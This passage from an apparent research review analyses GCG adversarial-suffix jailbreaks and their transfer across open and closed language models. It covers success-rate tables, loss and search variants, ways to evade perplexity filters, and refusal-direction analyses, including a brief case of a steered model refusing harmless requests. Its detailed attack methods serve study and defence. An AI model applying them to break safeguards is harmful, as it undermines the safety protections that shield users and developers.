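The paper's summaries also give different numbers from its table. The introduction claims success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later overview gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. The differences don't change the overall picture, but the GPT-4 rate is more than half in the overview and just under half in the table. The table is the better source because it shows what each number counts.

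The suffixes also worked on open-weight models that were not used in the search. The success rate was close to 100% on several of these models and clearly lower on others, such as ChatGLM-6B. The high rate on Pythia-12B is weak evidence of transfer, because just asking that model to begin with "Sure, here's" worked nearly every time.

After the automated test, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all then succeeded. The table excludes these successes, which reflect the researcher's skill as well as the suffix's effectiveness.

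### What four suffixes add to one

Pooled rates are higher than single rates almost by definition, and the gap depends on whether the suffixes fail on the same requests. The table allows a rough check for GPT-4. Three of the suffixes succeeded on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of the requests. If their failures were independent, the chance that all three fail would be

$$0.655 \times 0.709 \times 0.758 \approx 0.35$$

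and at least one would succeed on about 65% of the requests. The real pool had a fourth suffix as well, the weaker of the two from Vicuna, and it still reached only 46.9%.

The best suffix jailbroke GPT-4 on 134 of the 388 requests, and the other three together added 48 of the remaining 254. Two suffixes with success rates of 29.1% and 24.2% would have added nearly 120 if their successes had been independent of each other and of the best suffix's.

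Some of this overlap comes from the test's design. One suffix is the other two joined together, and GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests without any attack, so it would presumably answer those with any suffix. If it always does, and failures on the remaining requests are independent, the three suffixes should together succeed on about 58% of requests. The observed rate of 46.9% is well below that, so GPT-4 seems to have refused some requests whichever suffix the attacker used.

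The same calculation gives 93% for GPT-3.5, where the measured rate was 86.6%, and 63% for Claude 1, where it was 47.9%. PaLM 2 is the exception, with 63% expected from three suffixes and 66.0% measured from four. This may be because PaLM 2's replies are random, so trying a second suffix also meant drawing eight new replies.

The success rate of one suffix understates what an attacker can do with several, but estimating their combined success by multiplying their failure rates overstates it. An attacker in this test needed at most four queries per request, or 32 for PaLM 2. The attacker also needed a way to recognize success, which is easy when the goal is to get an answer.

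The "better of two" row has the same problem to a lesser degree. Zou and colleagues chose the better Vicuna suffix for each target after testing both, so an attacker who picked one in advance would do somewhat worse on average.

### How long to optimize, and on which surrogate

Longer optimization sometimes made transfer worse. Zou and colleagues tracked one run on the four surrogates and tested its suffixes on black-box models at different stages. The loss on the surrogates fell steeply and transfer improved during the first half of the run, but then the loss leveled off and transfer got worse. Extra steps can also hurt the transfer of image attacks. The results on commercial models above come from full runs of 500 steps, so suffixes from earlier in the search might have transferred better.

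The choice of surrogate may explain much of the difference between the OpenAI models and Claude 2. Zou and colleagues note that Vicuna is in some sense a distilled copy of ChatGPT because it learned from ChatGPT's replies. They add that attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. LMSYS, which built Vicuna, reports in its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), that it fine-tuned a LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT and shared online.

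The guess fits the success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2, but the table doesn't test it. The suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco worked 37.6% of the time on Claude 1, and PaLM 2 was vulnerable too, although Vicuna wasn't trained on either model's outputs. Anthropic's chat interface also seemed to filter requests before they reached Claude, which would lower the success rate there for reasons unrelated to Vicuna.

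Zou and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to make similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether attacks computed on them transfer better. They began by comparing suffixes optimized on different surrogates. Suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success against a group of black-box models. This suggests that a surrogate's training data matters, but we can't tell from an average over several targets whether the gain came from Claude, as the guess predicts, or from the others. Later work has examined more closely whether surrogates that resemble the target give better transfer.

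Parts of some suffixes were readable, whereas adversarial changes to an image usually mean nothing to a person. One fragment was roughly an instruction to restate the first sentence and open with agreement, which is what the loss rewards. Zou and colleagues had the impression that optimizing on more requests and more models made such fragments more likely. Any model trained on similar text might also follow an instruction that a person can half understand, so this could also be part of why the suffixes transferred. Other suffixes that worked had no such structure, and the researchers offer their observations about readability only as anecdotes.

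### Disclosure and what followed

Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they expected the exact strings in the paper to stop working. Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that the companies could block particular suffixes but that the researchers knew of no way to block all of them, since the search can produce new ones quickly. Anthropic told the newspaper that it was researching defenses and had more work to do. OpenAI and Google said they were continuing to strengthen their models.

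*Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 search methods derived from GCG and reports that AI agents can now design searches that outperform them when the attacker has the target's weights.

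## How reliably suffixes have transferred since 2023

The suffixes that jailbroke commercial chatbots in 2023 came from three runs of the GCG search. Each run draws its candidate tokens at random, so another run might have produced a much better or worse suffix. Later researchers ran the search many more times, tested the suffixes on more models and used stricter judges. They reproduced some of the transfer, mostly to models with weak safety training.

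### A test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, optimized three suffixes on each of 21 surrogates or groups of surrogates. They kept the 2023 settings of 20 tokens and 25 requests, and let each search run for up to 24 hours. They used Llama Guard, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, to judge the replies. They report how much a suffix raised the success rate compared with the request alone, so answers the target would have given without the suffix don't count.

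The targets were 13 open-weight chat models. Six (two each of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling) were trained for safety by preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The other seven, including Vicuna, were not.

Suffixes optimized on the 2023 surrogates (Vicuna alone, or Vicuna and Guanaco together) had no effect on average on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one of the Starling models. Some worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. They mostly failed on OpenChat, although it had no preference training for safety.

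Using the six preference-trained models as surrogates did not help. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 7B failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Often, though, the suffixes barely worked even on the models they were computed on. Those computed on Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that same model by only 4 points on average, and two of the three computed on both sizes together drew no harmful reply from either. A suffix that fails on its own surrogate is unlikely to work elsewhere, so these results partly reflect how hard the models are to attack at all. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines what determines whether a suffix transfers.

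Models that had learned safety only by imitating example replies were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues made one by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 on replies from the chat version. Without an attack, it gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 1.0% for one of the Starling models. GCG still broke it within the first few steps, because it had learned the chat model's refusals but not its resistance to suffixes.

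Meade, Patel and Reddy reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They gave these tests less weight because OpenAI could have blocked such suffixes without announcing it, and outsiders can't see what filters surround its models. The journal version of their paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), softened "not universal" to "not consistently transferable", which fits the results better because some suffixes did transfer.

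### Transferred suffixes in HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, ran 18 attacks on 33 models with one set of requests and one judge. By their count, earlier papers had used at least nine different test setups, so the results could not be compared. For the transfer version of GCG, they optimized suffixes on two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna. The table gives success rates for the 200 requests most like those in AdvBench, the 2023 benchmark. All the closed models date from 2023.

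| Closed model | Request alone | Request with a transferred suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June) | 16.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November) | 35.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4 (June) | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November) | 7.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 15.6% |

The suffixes clearly worked on GPT-3.5 and hardly at all on Claude 2. They raised the success rate on the June version of GPT-4 by four points, whereas three of the suffixes in the 2023 test had each succeeded on 24% to 35% of requests. The two tests used different model versions, requests and judges, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects better training. The interfaces to Claude and Gemini also had filters that Mazeika and colleagues could not switch off, so the results for those models reflect the model and its filter together.

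The first column matters because a high compliance rate with a suffix can make the suffix look like a strong attack even when the model complies just as often without it. On another 100 HarmBench requests, which each come with a background text for the model to work from, GPT-4 complied 47.5% of the time with a suffix and 52.0% of the time without one.

The same suffixes raised the success rate on the open-weight Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 48.4%, and on Mistral 7B from 46.0% to 84.3%. On Llama 2 70B, which was not a surrogate, the rate rose from 0.0% to 15.2%. So suffixes can transfer somewhat between sizes of Llama 2, at least when the search covers two other sizes and Vicuna.

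HarmBench also raises a doubt about the line Meade and colleagues drew between the two kinds of training. In their tests, neither Starling model gave harmful answers to more than 7.5% of plain requests on any benchmark. In HarmBench, Starling answered 65.0% of the 200 plain requests. The requests and judges differed, but Meade and colleagues also ran Starling with the same long system message as Llama 2, which tells the model to be safe and avoid harmful content. That message may explain some of the resistance they credit to preference optimization. Zephyr, which went through preference optimization purely to make it more helpful, answered 83.0% of the plain requests in HarmBench. The safety content of the training therefore seems to matter more than the method.

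### Why success rates disagree

Many early tests, including some in the 2023 paper, searched each reply for phrases typical of a refusal and counted the attack as successful if they found none. The list that Meade and colleagues reproduce includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal" and "unethical". Such a test therefore counts a model as refusing if it gives full instructions but adds that the act is illegal, and as jailbroken if the suffix confuses it and it rambles about something else.

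Mazeika and colleagues compared five judges, including one from GPTFuzz, an earlier jailbreak attack, on replies designed to expose such errors. The table shows the share of replies each judge labeled correctly.

| Judge | Refuses at first, then complies | Harmless text about something else | Harmful answer to a different request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| GPTFuzz's classifier | 68.9% | 96.3% | 35.2% |
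| Llama Guard | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 with a judging prompt | 89.0% | 100.0% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench's own classifier | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Phrase matching misclassified 72% of the harmless paragraphs as successful jailbreaks. Llama Guard classifies those paragraphs far more accurately but is poor at detecting replies that refuse first and comply afterward, so the low transfer rates that Meade and colleagues measured with it may be slight underestimates.

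When the judge looks for phrases on a list, the token limit on replies can also change the success rate by up to 30%, probably because a longer reply has more chances to contain a listed phrase. Mazeika and colleagues set the limit at 512 tokens, while Meade and colleagues set it at 64.

AdvBench, a benchmark used in suffix searches, may be narrower than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct harmful behaviors in it, and Meade and colleagues found the word "bomb" in 25 of its requests. A suffix can do well on such a set by working on a few kinds of request.

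Reported success rates also depend on the number of attempts. The 2023 paper's highest rates counted a request as solved if any of four suffixes worked. Meade and colleagues repeated the paper's direct attack on Llama 2 7B with the original phrase matching and found that results varied widely between runs. The 2023 suffix had succeeded on 84.0% of new requests. The best of their three suffixes succeeded on 59.7%, and the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. An attacker can run the search several times and keep the best suffix, so the best suffix's success rate is a fair measure of the danger if the surrogate shows which suffix is best, but it is much too high as a prediction of what one run will produce.

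### Loosening the loss

The 2023 loss rewards a suffix for making the surrogate begin its answer with one exact sentence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that this target is stricter than a jailbreak needs. A jailbroken model might begin its answer differently, so the search wastes effort forcing a phrase the model would not otherwise produce. Matching the exact wording and punctuation at the end of the sentence adds another constraint. Llama 3 and Gemma, for example, tend to put the first step's heading in bold, while Llama 2 does not, so requiring one format fits the suffix to one model's formatting.

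They added a plain-language instruction to the prompt on how the model should begin its response, and computed the loss on only the first two tokens of that opening. They also placed the adversarial text before the request and allowed it 100 tokens. They optimized it on 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on the 200 in the table above, using HarmBench's classifier to judge the responses. The rates below are averages of three runs with Llama 3 8B as the surrogate.

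| Model | GCG | Loosened loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the surrogate) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.8% | 13.5% |

The average over the seven targets rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, but the gain differed between two groups of targets. For Vicuna, Qwen2, Yi and GPT-3.5, the average rose from about 30% to 77%. For Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo, it rose from about 3% to 15%. Yang and colleagues also conclude that attacks can work as well on models with weaker defenses than the surrogate as on the surrogate itself, while transfer to models with equal or stronger defenses remains hard.

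In HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo answered 7.0% of the 200 requests with no attack and 5.8% of the same requests with GCG suffixes, so the GCG result is not evidence of transfer. Suffixes optimized with the loosened loss succeed at roughly twice the rate of plain requests.

Most of the gain came from the instruction. Adding it without shortening the loss raised the average to 44.8%, while shortening the loss without adding it lowered the average to 14.1%. But telling a model how to begin its answer is a weak jailbreak by itself, as the 2023 test of GPT-4 showed. The comparison by Yang and colleagues has no row for the instruction without adversarial text, so it doesn't separate the instruction's effect from the suffix's. The shorter loss mattered most against Llama 2, where transfer fell from 21% to 2.5% when the loss counted the whole opening.

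The same adversarial text also had very different success rates on other sets of requests. Against GPT-4 Turbo, it succeeded 15.4% of the time on questions collected from real attacks and 59.4% of the time on AIR-Bench, a set based on regulations and company policies. Against GPT-3.5, its success rate instead fell from 72.2% to 10.9% on the first set. Plain GCG reached 28.1% against GPT-4 Turbo on AIR-Bench, which suggests that many of those requests are easy to get answered.

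Both closed models were old when the paper appeared in July 2025. The GPT-3.5 version dated from January 2024 and the GPT-4 version from November 2023.

### Suppressing refusal and searching more broadly

The 2023 loss rewards agreement but has no separate penalty for refusing. Some later attacks add one, and one attack from 2025 tries to switch off the surrogate's refusal mechanism during the search. Its reported success rates are 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86% on GPT-4o-mini, 76% on GPT-4o, 66% on o3-mini, 54% on o1-mini and 48% on o1-preview. All of these OpenAI models except GPT-3.5 Turbo were released between May 2024 and January 2025, so they are newer than any closed model in HarmBench. The rates are also much higher than those of the loosened loss against GPT-4 Turbo. A proper comparison would need the same requests, judge and number of attempts, but the figures are evidence against treating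 the weak results on GPT-4 as an upper limit.

*Breadth Beats Depth*, from September 2026, keeps the loss unchanged but divides the search steps differently. GCG follows a single suffix for 500 steps, and a poor choice early on can cut it off from better suffixes. The new search starts ten runs of 30 steps each, then continues the four most promising for 50 steps each, for the same total of 500. The search never queries the target. To choose the four, it checks how many of the 20 requests have a low loss on the surrogate, then compares the average loss over all requests and over the harder half. It looks at the harder half separately because lowering the loss on requests the suffix has already solved can improve the overall average while the hard requests stay unsolved.

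It raised the success rate on both closed models in all of the following comparisons.

| Attack and surrogate | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ordinary search | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, broad search | GPT-3.5 Turbo, ordinary search | GPT-3.5 Turbo, broad search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Llama 2 7B | 44.8% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| GCG on Yi 1.5 9B | 42.5% | 61.0% | 49.5% | 76.5% |
| Loosened loss on Llama 2 7B | 41.7% | 54.2% | 63.2% | 83.5% |
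| Loosened loss on Yi 1.5 9B | 46.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 79.0% |

The broad search also cut GCG's time on Llama 2 from 471 minutes to 195. It helped little against Gemma 7B, the most resistant target, where GCG suffixes from Llama 2 went from 5.8% to 7.2%.

These absolute rates are harder to interpret than the gains. The test prompts end with an instruction on how to begin the reply, like the one in Yang and colleagues' method, and the paper doesn't report a success rate for the requests without adversarial text. The instruction may explain why GCG suffixes from Llama 2, tested on Vicuna with the same requests and classifier, succeeded 18.7% of the time in the 2025 paper and 73.8% in the 2026 paper. The results for Yi also lack usable error margins, because a caption in the paper describes the standard deviations as placeholders.

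The results on the two closed models are also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The GPT-3.5 version was more than two and a half years old when the paper appeared, and Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025.

### Filters on improbable text

GCG lowers its loss with whatever tokens work, and the result usually looks like gibberish. A company can exploit this by running a small language model over each message and measuring how surprising the text is. The usual measure is perplexity,

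$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the message. If each token has a probability of 1 in 40 given the ones before it, the perplexity is 40. Suppose that is typical of ordinary requests, and that the tokens of a suffix have probabilities of about 1 in 20,000. A 15-token request with a 20-token suffix then has a perplexity of about 1,400, and a filter with a threshold of 500 blocks it.

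An attacker can hide the suffix in a longer message. With 180 tokens of ordinary text around the same suffix, the perplexity falls to about 75, and the filter lets the message through. A defender can fix this by checking the message in short chunks, because the chunk with the suffix still has high perplexity. Yang and colleagues concede that a filter of this kind still detects their improved attack. However, a strict threshold can also block legitimate messages, since ordinary users send improbable text such as serial numbers and fragments of code.

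An attacker can instead search for a suffix that reads like normal text, but there are far fewer of these to choose from. At any position, at most 100 tokens can have a probability of 1% or more, so at most $10^{40}$ of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes consist only of such tokens.

HarmBench gives a rough idea of how much less often attacks succeed when their prompts look more like ordinary text. One of its attacks, AutoDAN, uses a genetic algorithm to evolve jailbreaks that people wrote, so its prompts read far more naturally than GCG's. When Mazeika and colleagues ran both attacks directly on the target model, AutoDAN succeeded about as often as GCG on Vicuna 7B (89.5% against 90.0%) but far less often on Llama 2 7B (0.5% against 34.5%).

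In several cases, readable prompts worked better than suffixes against closed models. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite each request, with GPT-4 as both target and judge, and then sent the finished prompts to other models. GPT-4 Turbo complied 81.9% of the time, compared with 21.0% for transferred suffixes, and Gemini Pro complied 32.7% of the time, compared with 15.6%. No Claude model complied with any of the rewritten prompts, although suffixes had worked 11.0% of the time on Claude 1. GPT-4 Turbo is closely related to GPT-4, which probably helped the prompts transfer. This method needs neither gradients nor an open-weight surrogate, so withholding weights doesn't prevent it.

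A perplexity filter has little to detect in readable adversarial prompts, and stopping them takes a safeguard classifier that judges what a message means. Training a model against suffixes can also leave it vulnerable to readable prompts. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on GCG suffixes that they kept recomputing as the model changed. Neither transferred suffixes nor GCG run directly on the trained model succeeded on any of the 200 requests, but readable prompts that a language model had refined against the trained model succeeded 76.5% of the time.

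## What predicts transfer between language models

In HarmBench, the same suffixes often worked on GPT-3.5 and almost never on Claude 2. Researchers have looked for measurements that predict such differences. Some describe properties of one model, such as how strongly a request triggers refusal and how much a suffix weakens that reaction. Others compare the surrogate with the target.

### The refusal direction

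While a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes a vector for every token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested whether refusal corresponds to one direction in the space of these vectors. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the vectors within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

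$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the vector at a given layer and token position when the model reads instruction $t$. They calculated $r$ for every layer and each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then tried each candidate on other instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

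To remove the direction from a vector $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it. If $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, the result is

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (10, 5)$. The part along $\hat{r}$ has size $6 + 4 = 10$, and removing it leaves $(4, -3)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$.

Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the change they refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

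Arditi and colleagues also tested whether an adversarial suffix acts on this direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The vector at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain instructions and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it resembled the vector for a harmless instruction. Attention heads move information between tokens, and the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix. The test covered one suffix on one small model, and they do not present it as a full explanation.

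Later work suggests that describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they have distinct directions, although steering a model along any of them has similar effects. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two results from 2025. One team found families of directions that control refusal. Another separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

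### Which suffixes carry over

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to define three possible predictors of transfer. Let $v$ be a model's refusal direction, $a$ the vector the model computes for a request alone, and $b$ the vector for the same request with a suffix.

- The request's pull toward refusal is $a \cdot v$.
- The suffix's push away from refusal is $a \cdot v - b \cdot v$.
- The sideways shift is the length of the part of $b - a$ that is at right angles to $v$.

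In the two-number example, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (10, 5)$, the request's pull is $a \cdot v = 10$. If a suffix changes $a$ to $b = (8, -1)$, the pull falls to 4, so the push is 6. The rest of the change is $(1.6, -1.2)$, which has length 2, so the sideways shift is 2.

Ball and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and ran GCG on each with 100 different random seeds, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They tested every suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimized for, which gave 990,000 results per model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time in a check. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests on the same model. They tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

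The table shows how strongly each predictor was associated with success when all three were considered together. A positive number means that higher values of the predictor went with more success. The four numbers with asterisks are not statistically significant.

| Transfer tested | Request's pull | Suffix's push | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Qwen | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Within Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
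| Within Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Within Llama 3.2 | −0.18* | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 to Qwen | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen to Llama 3.2 | −1.64* | −0.99* | 1.59* |

Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when one predictor increases by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages. On Qwen, a push one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by $e^{3.05} \approx 21$, so a 1% chance becomes about 18%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises a 1% chance to only about 3%.

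The suffix's push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's pull was stronger. The sideways shift was a minor predictor whose sign varied between models, although by itself it was associated with more success on all four. The three predictors and their interactions accounted for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

Similarity in meaning between requests was a much weaker guide to whether a suffix found for one would work on another. Ball and colleagues measured this similarity using both the attacked model's own vectors and those of a separate sentence-comparison model. Suffixes transferred more often between more similar requests, but similarity never explained more than 4.8% of the variation. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others.

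These are correlations, so the team also tried changing the predictors. They rewrote requests to alter how strongly each one pulled the model toward refusal. A stronger pull went with fewer successes, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They also changed the GCG loss to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate over 20 requests from 1.38% to 2.14% at best, and rewarding too large a push lowered it. Rewarding a sideways shift raised the number of successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000, but with only 100 suffixes, one or two strong ones could account for the difference. Both results are consistent with the correlations, but the gains are small in absolute terms.

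Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. So few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 that the analysis found no significant predictors of transfer in that direction. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, reports a similar asymmetry for jailbreaks in general: attackers with access to an advanced model can threaten models with weaker safety training. These findings suggest that attacks will transfer less often to a closed model with stronger safety training than any open-weight surrogate.

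### Suffixes tied to one model

A suffix must push the target away from refusal, but the search measures its effect only on the surrogate. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how this effect differs between models. They appended a short template about the input's intent, then scored each input token's importance by how much deleting that token alone changed the model's prediction.

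In the paper's example, a suffix computed on the 7B version of Llama 2 received 63% of the importance on that model. The share of the two words that revealed the harmful intent fell from 58% without the suffix to 15% with it. On the 13B version, the suffix received only 35% and the two words 26%, and the model refused. This resembles the attention shift that Arditi and colleagues found, except that here the distraction weakened on another model.

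The suffix was also fragile on the model it was made for. When Lin and colleagues swapped its two halves, the suffix's share of importance on the 7B model fell from 63% to 40%, and the model refused again. They conclude that such suffixes depend on the exact token sequence and the surrogate's exact weights, which is a form of overfitting.

Their transfer tests with GCG suffixes from Llama 2 7B gave very uneven results. The table shows the share of 520 AdvBench requests that got a reply with no typical refusal phrase, and the average harmfulness score from GPT-3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

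| Target | No refusal phrase | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 1.05 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 3.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 3.24 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 1.80 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 |

The rates for the two closed models are probably too high. Replies from o1-preview lacked a refusal phrase 43% of the time, but their average harmfulness was barely above the minimum. The Mistral result is also weak evidence of transfer, since that model complied with 46% of plain requests in HarmBench.

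Lin and colleagues also built an attack that rewords the neutral parts of a request instead of adding a suffix. Token importance differed between models only about a seventh as much as it did with GCG, and GPT-4's replies contained no refusal phrases 97.7% of the time. This supports their explanation, but the comparison is loose because the attack took a few queries per request.

### Similar models share weaknesses

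Suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, even though one would expect the two models to be similar. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured similarity directly across 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model can serve as surrogate or target for the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs.

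Two models' internal vectors cannot be compared number by number. The vectors may have different lengths, and, as the proof by Gupta and colleagues shows, two networks can store the same information in different coordinates. Angell and colleagues therefore compared neighborhoods:

1. They ran each model on the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its vector for the last token, about 80% of the way through the layers.
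2. For each prompt, they listed the 100 prompts whose vectors were closest to it in that model.
3. They compared the lists from the two models by dividing the number of neighbor relations that the models shared by the number found in either model:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbor relations in the two models. If the models' 100-prompt neighbor lists share 50 prompts on average, the similarity is $50/150 \approx 0.33$. Unrelated lists would share about one prompt by chance, for a similarity of about 0.005. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change the similarity, and it makes no difference to attacks on the input.

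The jailbreak experiments combined 33 known strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, and collected ten replies to each input from every model. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A jailbreak's strength on the surrogate was its average score over the ten replies, and it counted as successful on the target if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher.

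They then used AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the target. AUROC is the probability that a jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the surrogate than one that fails. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the surrogate predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates the two groups perfectly.

An attack's strength on the surrogate generally predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar. None of the highly similar pairs had weak transfer by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relation between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives only 15 distinct pairs.

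Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, so their 380 pairs have only 190 distinct values and don't show the asymmetry that Ball and colleagues found. AUROC also measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate predicts whether it transfers, not how often jailbreaks transfer. A well-defended target could refuse nearly everything and still have a high AUROC if the few jailbreaks that worked were the strongest on the surrogate. High similarity may therefore be compatible with the 1.4% success rate between two Llama 2 models, although those models were not among Angell and colleagues' 20.

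An attacker cannot calculate this similarity for a closed model, because that requires the model's internal vectors. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses replies from previously tested models to predict how easily a new model can be jailbroken, without access to its weights.

### The same data and a different training run

If similarity matters, an attacker might try to train a surrogate on the same data as the target. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that this would help less than one might expect. They started with 75 base models of one billion parameters, using 25 sets of pretraining data and three random seeds for each. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, producing 150 models. They sent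 each of these models 3,212 existing jailbreak prompts, collected 20 replies to each prompt, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Using the same data barely helped transfer unless the two models also came from the same run. Repeating a run with its original seed on different hardware did little better, with a correlation of 0.844, because small differences in computation accumulate. The pattern held at 150 and 300 million parameters and with different safety data.

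The strongest jailbreaks carried over well. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that broke one model most often. Those prompts broke a model from another training run on the same data 93% as often, and a model trained on different data 92% as often. The exact ranking was less stable. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a model from another run only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for a model from the same run.

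All of these models had the same architecture and safety training, which probably raised every correlation. The prompts were ordinary jailbreaks written in advance, not suffixes optimized on one of the models. Optimized suffixes are likely to depend more on the particular run, as the fragility of Lin's suffix suggests, but Chang and colleagues did not test this.

### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

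Zou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an attacker who cannot obtain the target's training run can still copy its behavior and compute attacks on the copy. Angell and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one open model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. They used three student-teacher pairs from different families and collected the teacher's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, they also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals in the training data.

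Similarity between Gemma 2 27B and its student, Qwen 2.5 14B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means their neighbor lists went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbors to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the increase came early in training. Similarity hardly changed in a control pair from the same family, perhaps because the two models were already so similar.

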